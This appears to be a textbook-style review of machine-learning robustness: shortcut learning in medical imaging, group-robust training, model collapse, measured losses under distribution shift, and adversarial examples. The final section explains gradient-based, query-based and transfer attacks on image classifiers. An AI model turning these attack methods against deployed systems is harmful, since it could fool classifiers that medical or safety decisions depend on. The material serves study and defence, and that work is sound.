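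Zech and colleagues found this problem in real scans. They trained a neural network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH to detect pneumonia. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospital systems, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

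Much of the pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied more than nine in ten of the positive scans, and a rule that ignored the image and ranked each scan by its hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn such a rule, since Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. On scans from a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank them, the pneumonia network's AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

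To test the explanation, they built training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two systems. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rates differed at each site.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC at the same two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both sites | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at the NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

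The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the more the internal test overstated performance elsewhere. How much the shortcut damaged performance in Indiana is less certain. The Indiana data had only 39 positive scans, so the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the original experiment, the network trained on both systems also had a higher AUC in Indiana than the networks trained on one system alone (0.725 and 0.756), although those intervals overlap too. The clearest harm was the misleading internal test result.

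Removing visible marks from X-rays may not be enough to hide which hospital they came from. Technicians had placed metal tokens in the corners of the X-rays, which helped to identify the hospital. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each sufficient to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. Using scans from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error on the test scans, and the pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% in the wards.

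A test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut that exists everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. That model would pass a test at any hospital that treats patients the same way, then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

**Waterbirds.** Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with a known shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a standard image network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four groups formed by type of bird and background. This weakness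 didn't show up in training accuracy because the network had fitted the training images perfectly in all four groups.

### Training for the worst group

Developers who know about a shortcut could discard data until it no longer predicts the label. In the scanner example, only 900 of 18,000 training slides have a mark that disagrees with the diagnosis, so a balanced set would keep 1,800 slides and lose the other 90%. Group-robust training keeps all the data and changes the objective instead. With P_g as the distribution of examples in group g, the aim is to find the model f that minimises

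R_group(f) = max over g of E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from P_g

In the scanner example, the groups are the four combinations of mark and diagnosis. The model that reads the mark has 100% error in two groups, while the model that reads the tissue has 10% error in all four. This objective therefore selects the tissue model despite its lower test accuracy. It also limits the risk under any change in how common the groups are, because the risk on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group risks and can't exceed the largest one. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each update to the model by the weight of the example's group.

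The objective fails if a network is large enough to fit every training example, because every group's loss is then close to zero and there is nothing left to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour is the label and gender the shortcut, ordinary and group-robust training both reached only 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, solved the problem for group-robust training. With a strong penalty on large parameters, its worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%, since a model that can't fit everything gets the lowest average loss by fitting the large groups at the expense of the small ones.

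Sagawa and colleagues then tuned each method separately and compared them with simple reweighting, which samples every group equally often. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

| Average / worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group-robust training |
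|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Reweighting achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks but none on the text task. Both methods lost some average accuracy. The Waterbirds figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings on a validation set where each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder for developers who have only skewed data.

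The biggest practical limit is that every training example needs a group label, so somebody has to suspect the shortcut and record it. The groups don't have to be exact. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%. But the method can't help if a group is empty. If the scanner mark had agreed with the diagnosis on every training slide, there would have been no way to tell from the data which feature to trust.

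Some methods try to work without group labels. In Just Train Twice (Liu et al.), developers first train a simple model, then train a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first model relies on the scanner mark, the slides it gets wrong are those where the mark points to the wrong label.

Wrong labels interfere with both approaches. Suppose the mark agrees with the true diagnosis on 9,500 of 10,000 slides and a random 1% of labels are wrong. Then the mark will seem misleading on 95 of the 9,500 slides and correct on 5 of the other 500. Mark and label will disagree on 590 slides (95 plus the remaining 495), and 95 of these are mislabelled. The error rate is therefore 16% in the groups that the training emphasises, compared with 1% overall.

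### Text and images made by earlier models

Generative models, which produce text or images, often train on data from the web, where the output of earlier models is now common. Suppose a generator of tissue slides reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and 1 slide in 1,000 shows a rare tumour. If each later generator trains only on 1,000 slides from the one before it, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that the second generator's training data contains no example of the tumour. In that case, no later generator will train on one either.

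In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse. In its early stage, models lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In its late stage, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Shumailov and colleagues prove a version of this for normal distributions. If each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous generation's estimated distribution, the variance shrinks to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

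They also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuning each generation on text that the previous one had produced from Wikipedia articles. Performance on real articles got worse, and by the ninth generation the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

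Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that such experiments mostly replace old data with new, whereas data on the web accumulate. They compared the two cases for linear regression, where each generation adds T examples with d input variables and noise of variance σ². With c = σ²d / (T − d − 1), the expected error after n generations is

- c · n if each generation's data replace the previous data
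- c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the data accumulate.

If each new batch replaces the old data, each generation adds a fixed amount c to the squared error. If data accumulate instead, the n-th batch makes up only 1/n of the training set, so its noise adds c/n². These terms never sum to more than cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100c with replacement and about 1.63c with accumulation.

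Small language models trained on simple children's stories followed the same pattern. Their error rose when generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to it. The larger training set does not fully explain this difference, since models trained on a purely generated set of the same size still got worse, though more slowly. The "real" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment did not test whether models lose the variety found in human writing.

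The two groups also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing, while for Shumailov and colleagues it begins with the loss of rare cases, which may barely affect the average error. In an experiment with generated faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. Details such as glasses disappeared from the output, which is early model collapse by Shumailov and colleagues' definition.

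Researchers don't yet know which condition the web resembles. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that the training sets of Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over three versions, which suggests accumulation. But the size of a training set doesn't show how much human writing is in it or whether rare material survived the developers' filters. Their experiments also left out fresh human data in each generation, changes in the amount of generated data, and human filtering, all of which can occur on the web. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical paper from 2026, predicts that generations of models trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured dataset instead of degrading. That result is for linear networks, and the paper calls for extending it to nonlinear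 ones. To be sure of keeping human data, developers need to be able to identify it, but Shumailov and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet track generated text at the scale of the web.

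## Natural shift after deployment and how much performance it costs

After a model is released, its inputs can change because it is used in a new place, the equipment that records them is replaced, different people start to use it, or time passes. Researchers have measured performance losses from all of these changes, ranging from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. Part of that range comes from how they picked their data and what they compared.

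### Testing ImageNet models again

Shift can occur even when researchers try to avoid it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Like the original creators, they took photographs from Flickr, choosing ones uploaded at around the same time, and hired crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. Existing models' accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set of 10,000 photographs, which later papers call ImageNet-V2. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

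To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let e be a model's error rate on the old test set and e′ its error rate on the new one, and let R and R′ be its risks on the distributions behind them. Then

e′ − e = (e′ − R′) + (R′ − R) + (R − e)

The first part is luck in drawing the new photographs, which with 10,000 of them amounts to about one point at most. The last part is overfitting to the old test set, a plausible suspect because researchers had spent years choosing models that did well on those same photographs. If that were the explanation, newer models should have gained little on the new set. In fact they gained slightly more there:

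new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The ranking of the models also hardly changed. The remaining explanation is a difference between the two distributions. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly when they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, so small differences in how people filter a dataset can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points.

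Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested models on damaged copies of existing photographs. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies computer-generated corruptions such as noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and heavy image compression. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts 75 of these corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness to corruption barely changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks, even though ResNets are far more accurate on clean photographs.

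Generated corruptions let researchers change one thing at a time without changing the labels. But the test treats the corruption in every photograph as new to the model. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the objection that this underestimates robustness in many applications, because a deployed model may encounter the same corruption repeatedly. A scratched camera lens, for example, leaves the same mark on every picture, and a model could adapt to it.

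### New hospitals, cameras and regions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Standard models performed worse under the shift in all ten. The table shows five of them.

| Task | What is new in use | Source of the in-distribution score | In distribution | Out of distribution |
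|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | Hospital | Other slides from the training hospitals | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identify animals in camera-trap photographs (macro F1) | Camera | Other photographs from the training cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classify land use in satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | Years | A model that also trained on later images | 48.6% | 32.3% |
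| Detect wheat heads in field photographs (accuracy) | Place and time | A model that also trained on the new fields | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Complete computer code (accuracy on method and class names) | Code repository | Other code from the training repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Macro F1 averages a score for each species that reflects both missed animals and wrong identifications, so rare species matter as much as common ones. In the tumour task, the new hospital differs mainly in how it stains and scans tissue, much like the fourth hospital in the earlier examples.

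The third column matters because a new setting can be harder for any model. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which farmers grow more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to detect. Let f be a model trained on the old fields and g a model trained on a mixture of old and new ones. Then

R_deploy(f) − R_train(f) = [R_deploy(f) − R_deploy(g)] + [R_deploy(g) − R_train(f)]

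The first bracket is the performance lost by not training on the new fields, and the second mostly reflects how much harder those fields are. Suppose f scores 90% on the old fields and 70% on the new ones, while g, which was trained on the new fields, scores 75% on them. Then only 5 points of the 20-point drop come from the mismatch in training.

Koh and colleagues measured the first bracket for wheat and satellite images, and the whole difference for tumours and camera traps. Using the whole difference is reasonable for camera traps, because they split many cameras at random and there is no reason to expect the test cameras to be harder. The tumour test has only one new hospital, so some of its 22.9-point loss could come from harder slides.

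These figures show how large the loss from natural shift can be, but not the typical loss or how often losses this large occur, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops. They also list real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as changes of location in object recognition for self-driving cars and changes of year or product category in sentiment classification of Amazon reviews.

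Special training methods rarely helped. Group-robust training, which had worked well on Waterbirds, raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0% in detecting toxic comments, but on the tumour slides it scored 68.4%, against 70.3% for ordinary training.

### The passage of time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, trained models on data from earlier years and tested them on data from later ones.

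| Task | Last training year | Score in the training period | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school yearbook portraits | About 1970 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 2015 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Whether a patient will return to hospital within 15 days | 2013 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital (AUC) | 2013 | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Topic of a news article from its headline | 2015 | 79.4% | 70.4% |

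In a sixth task, classifying research papers by subject from their titles, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 45.9%. The abstract of *Wild-Time* gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops on these six tasks average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. Yao and colleagues also chose datasets because they showed large drops.

Models lost 16.3 points on satellite images in one benchmark and 4.0 in the other. The larger loss comes from Koh and colleagues, who scored each model on its worst region, while Yao and colleagues averaged over all images and left a shorter gap between training and testing. In an example from WILDS, a model classified land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

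A model doesn't necessarily get worse every year. The yearbook model did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, perhaps because some older styles came back. On the hospital tasks, however, performance declined from one period to the next. Yao and colleagues also mention a system that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It worked very well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual incidence in 2013.

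Training on each period in chronological order raised accuracy on the research papers from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on the satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. None of the 13 methods that Yao and colleagues tested was consistently better than ordinary training.

### A sepsis warning system

Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The model had an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in 2018 and 2019, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

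Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Nearly one in five hospital stays triggered an alert, so staff would have had to check many patients for each case of sepsis they found.

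The difference in AUC reflects more than shift. Epic had developed the model several years earlier on patients from three other health systems, so both place and time had changed. But Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined the onset of sepsis differently, and the AUC depends heavily on timing. When Wong and colleagues included scores from the first three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, though a score that rises only after onset is much less useful as a warning.

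Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. In 2022 it released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. It also made the model rely less on orders for antibiotics, which show that a doctor already suspects an infection. Local training addresses the differences between hospitals, but a hospital's patients and practices can still change afterwards.

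### Accuracy on the line

Models lose accuracy under natural shift, but often by a predictable amount. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy in distribution against its accuracy out of distribution, rescaling both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% for the satellite images.

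The line usually lay below the diagonal on which the two accuracies are equal. Larger networks, longer training and more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not above it. Developers who know the line from other models can therefore predict how well a new model will do after the same shift. The bound from Ben-David and colleagues only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, so it does not explain this regularity.

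Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes follow normal distributions centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with direction θ, scaled to length 1, has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). After the shift, the centre is αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation is γσ. The new accuracy is

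Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ))

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. That gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

The slope α/γ depends on the shift, not the classifier. With a slope of 0.7, an accuracy of 95% falls to about 87.5%, and an accuracy of 80% falls to about 72%.

The derivation also shows when the line should fail. An attacker who knows θ can choose Δ to point against it, so that θ·Δ is no longer small. Pretraining on other data may give a model information about Δ. Noise can also break the pattern if it varies in different directions from the original data. Miller and colleagues tested this last case on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A line explained 44% of the variation between models when the noise was equally strong in every direction, and 93% when the noise varied in the same directions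 as the photographs.

The most worrying exception for medicine is the tumour dataset from WILDS. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on slides from the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this variation, and training on heavily altered copies of the slides only reduced it. A developer who chose between such models by their test scores from the training hospitals could release one that fails at a new hospital.

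### Why synthetic corruption was a poor guide

A model that does better on corrupted or new photographs may simply be a better model overall. To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy after the shift, and β gives the accuracy after the shift expected of standard models with the same acc₁. For example, Recht and colleagues' formula predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on the old ImageNet test will get 68.6% on ImageNet-V2. If it gets 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 percentage points.

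Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had a feature or training method meant to make them robust. Robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Many methods helped with the noise or blur they were designed for, but left accuracy on new photographs about where the model's accuracy on the original test set would predict. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, which suggests that equal accuracy on both is a realistic target for models.

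One likely reason is that synthetic corruptions alter pixels in a few well-defined ways, while new photographs also differ in their objects, arrangement and lighting. A network that has learned to ignore grainy noise may still fail to recognise a chair from behind. Synthetic training can help when it matches the natural change. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred images improved performance on photographs with real blur. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes a way to select corruptions that predict natural robustness better than the existing benchmarks do. The weak relationship that Taori and colleagues found therefore applies to the corruptions in common use at the time, and not necessarily to all synthetic corruptions.

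Effective robustness doesn't help if a method lowers accuracy overall. In a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained on images altered to cause errors averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without this training.

### Language models and new users

For language models, a shift can mean that people ask for different things. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used real prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained 81 models on prompts from particular periods, user groups or locations, paired with the OpenAI models' answers. They tested their models in 192 settings where the prompts came from a later period, another group or another location.

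In each test, two models answered the same 100 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer to each prompt was better. One model had been trained on the old prompts and the other on prompts like those in the test. The 73% "average loss" means that the model trained on the old prompts lost 73% of these comparisons, not that its accuracy fell by 73%. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison.

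| What changed | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won | Similarity of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Location | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The rest were mostly ties. The last column uses MAUVE, a measure of how much two collections of text overlap, which averaged 0.96 for random samples of the prompts. The average was 73%, but the rows varied widely. Over time, the two models were fairly evenly matched, although the older one did worse as the delay grew. Across user groups and locations, it almost never won.

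The size of the measured shift does not explain this pattern, because prompts differed least between user groups. The design of the tests may explain some of it. In the tests over time, the comparison model trained on every month up to the test, including the older model's training months. In the other tests, the two models trained on different groups or locations. Language may also have contributed to the result for locations, because one of the examples from Paris is in French, although Seegmiller and Preum restricted the data to English prompts.

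The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest did no better than the others, losing 45% of its comparisons over time and 89% across user groups. The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its existing customers' questions and then gains a different kind of customer.

### Pretrained models for tables and for detecting AI text

Tabular foundation models train on many tables, often artificial ones, and can then make predictions for a new table from labelled example rows without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on up to three tasks. They report AUC losses of 0.003 to 0.060. Losses were largest for predicting high lead levels in children's blood, where the test children came from households at a different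 poverty level. They were smallest for predicting whether people vote, where the training data came from other US regions and the test data came from the South.

Loza and colleagues conclude that every model got worse under shift, but their breakdown by type of pretraining includes some negative performance losses, so a few models did slightly better on the new data. The third task, predicting whether people will repay a home loan, is meant to represent label shift. A pure label shift would not change a fixed model's AUC, which doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. The drop in AUC must therefore come from something else, such as a change in the borrowers within each class, or sampling noise, since the in-distribution test had only 278 borrowers.

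Models pretrained on real tables had the highest scores after the shift, but they had also scored higher before it. Their scores fell by an average of 0.019, compared with 0.012 for models pretrained on artificial tables.

Detectors of AI-written text can fail much more severely. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, to tell human writing from machine writing. They report that on MAGE, a benchmark with ten kinds of text, the detector caught 80.1% of machine text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text, after training on all ten kinds. When they left one kind out of training and tested on it, the detector caught 58.8% on average at the same rate of wrong flags, and 27.4% for one set of news texts.

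Performance often fell further when the whole benchmark changed. A detector trained on reviews of scientific papers caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews but only 3.4% of the machine text in MAGE. But a detector trained on MAGE still caught 89.6% of the machine text in HC3, a collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT.

On kinds of text it had not trained on, the detector also gave 60.4% of human-written samples at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. The average AUC was still 0.934, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If machine texts score 0.999 and human texts score 0.98, for example, the ranking is good, but a teacher who uses a threshold of 0.95 would accuse all the human writers. To set a safe threshold, the operator would need human writing of the new kind.

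Shen and colleagues adapted the detector using ten human and ten machine texts of the new kind, all labelled, and combined the adapted version with the original. This raised the average catch rate in the MAGE test from 58.8% to 69.0%, still well below the 80.1% the detector reached on familiar kinds of text.

### Has broader pretraining solved the problem?

Training on larger and more varied data has reduced some of the accuracy lost to natural shift. It was the only approach in Taori and colleagues' tests that gave robustness to several natural shifts, but the gains were small. On shifts between image datasets, the best of these models scored 1 to 2 percentage points above the accuracy predicted from their standard test results. Quantity alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below its predicted accuracy.

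Pretraining seems to help with a shift only if it covers the change that occurs in use. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet put camera-trap models on a different line from models trained from scratch. They suggest that ImageNet may help with a new camera position because it shows objects from many angles. For satellite images, which are all views from above, pretraining raised accuracy both before and after the shift but left the models on the same line. Pretraining also did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable for the tumour slides.

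Fine-tuning can undo part of the benefit. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These models lost less accuracy on a new version of the CIFAR-10 test than standard models did, but fine-tuning them on CIFAR-10 removed this advantage. Seegmiller and Preum's results fit this pattern, since the two models in each comparison started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the prompts used for fine-tuning. Broad pretraining has therefore reduced the problem where it covers the new conditions, but part of the problem now comes from the narrower data that developers use to adapt a model to a task.

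It is less clear how far this applies to the largest models of 2026. Seegmiller and Preum used GPT-4o only as a judge, and the tabular models and text detectors are specialised systems. A frontier model may have trained on text from so many places and users that its training data already covers a new group of customers. Its developers would still need to test it on labelled examples from that group. To separate the performance lost to the mismatch from the difficulty of the task, they could compare the model with a copy that had also trained on examples from the group, as Koh and colleagues did with wheat fields.

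## Adversarial examples: input changes chosen by an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. An attacker who knows the parameters of an ordinary image classifier can often bring its accuracy close to zero with changes that a person would hardly notice.

### The attacker's problem

Given an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

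maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the threat model allows. The attacker searches A(x), the set of all inputs within ε of x, for the input with the highest loss. That loss is the maximum inside the worst-case risk R_worst. The 0–1 loss is of little use in this search because it stays at 0 until the model makes an error, so it doesn't show which small changes bring the model closer to one. Attackers instead use a smooth loss, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t minimises the loss for t.

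The budget also depends on how the attacker's change is measured. Chen and Liu list four common measures, which can rank the same two changes in opposite orders:

| Norm | What it measures | 0.1 added to each of 1,000 inputs | 1 added to a single input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of inputs changed | 1,000 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the changes | 100 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean distance | 3.16 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 0.1 | 1 |

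Most of the experiments below use ℓ∞, which lets the attacker change every pixel a little.

### Why small changes can be enough

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how small changes add up in a linear model. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results to get a score, and answers "tumour" if the score is above zero. A slide scores 0.5, and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Lowering an input with a positive weight by 0.1, or raising one with a negative weight by 0.1, reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Doing this to all 1,000 inputs reduces the score by 1.0, to −0.5, and the model misses the tumour. In general, if the attacker can change each of n inputs by up to ε and the average size of the weights is m, the score can move by up to ε · m · n.

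Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input goes up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Overturning the margin of 0.5 would take a change of about 16 standard deviations. The attacker's advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs. It is a factor of 32 here and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. A model can therefore do well on noisy photographs and still fail on much smaller changes chosen by an attacker.

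For the same reason, training on random noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks on MNIST digits, allowing the attacker to change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network got 89.4% of the adversarial examples wrong. A network trained with random changes of 0.25 to each pixel still got 86.2% wrong, but training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

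### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each input, but an attacker who knows its parameters can calculate the gradient ∇ₓℓ, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear and takes one step of the full permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

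This is the best possible attack on a linear classifier with two classes. It raised the error rate of one such classifier, which separated handwritten 3s and 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can miss. On ImageNet, the one-step attack caused an error rate of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey. A budget 16 times larger barely helped the attacker. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

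x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x_now), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a pixel that started at 100 can reach 108 after four steps. A fifth step upwards would take it to 110, so Π returns it to 108.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined how close PGD comes to the maximum loss. For each of several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments can't rule out rare points with a much higher loss, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

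### Attacks that see only the model's answers

An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers can still estimate the gradient. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can nudge the input a small distance h in a direction u and compare the losses:

slope along u ≈ [ℓ(f(x + h·u), y) − ℓ(f(x − h·u), y)] / 2h

With 1,000 inputs, measuring every slope would take 2,000 queries per step, so practical attacks measure fewer directions, which gives a rougher estimate. If the model returns only its top answer, the attacker needs extra queries to find out how far the input can move before the answer changes. Chen and Liu therefore judge an attack by the number of queries it uses as well as its success rate.

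Transfer attacks can avoid these queries. The attacker trains or downloads a similar model, called the surrogate, makes adversarial examples for it and submits them to the target. This often works even when the two models have different designs and training sets. Models also tend to make the same mistake. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear classifier adversarial examples made on a deep network, the two models chose the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong.

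The strength of a transferred attack depends on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist PGD, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Under the seven-step attack, its accuracy was 50.0% when they calculated the attack on the network itself, 64.2% when they used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a copy with ordinary training. A developer who ran only the last test would conclude that attacks lower this network's accuracy by about one percentage point.

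### What explains the weakness

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to overfitting or to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they arise because networks are too linear. Their evidence included the success of the one-step attack and the existence of adversarial examples for plain linear classifiers. They also found that once a change in the attack direction is large enough to cause an error, larger changes in that direction usually cause one too, which would be unexpected if errors came from small, isolated pockets of inputs.

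*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption that a network acts as a single linear function around an image. Many networks are linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders. The straight line from an image to its one-step adversarial version crossed many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did, which refutes the assumption. The result counts less against the weaker claim that many small effects add up, since the slopes in neighbouring regions may be similar.

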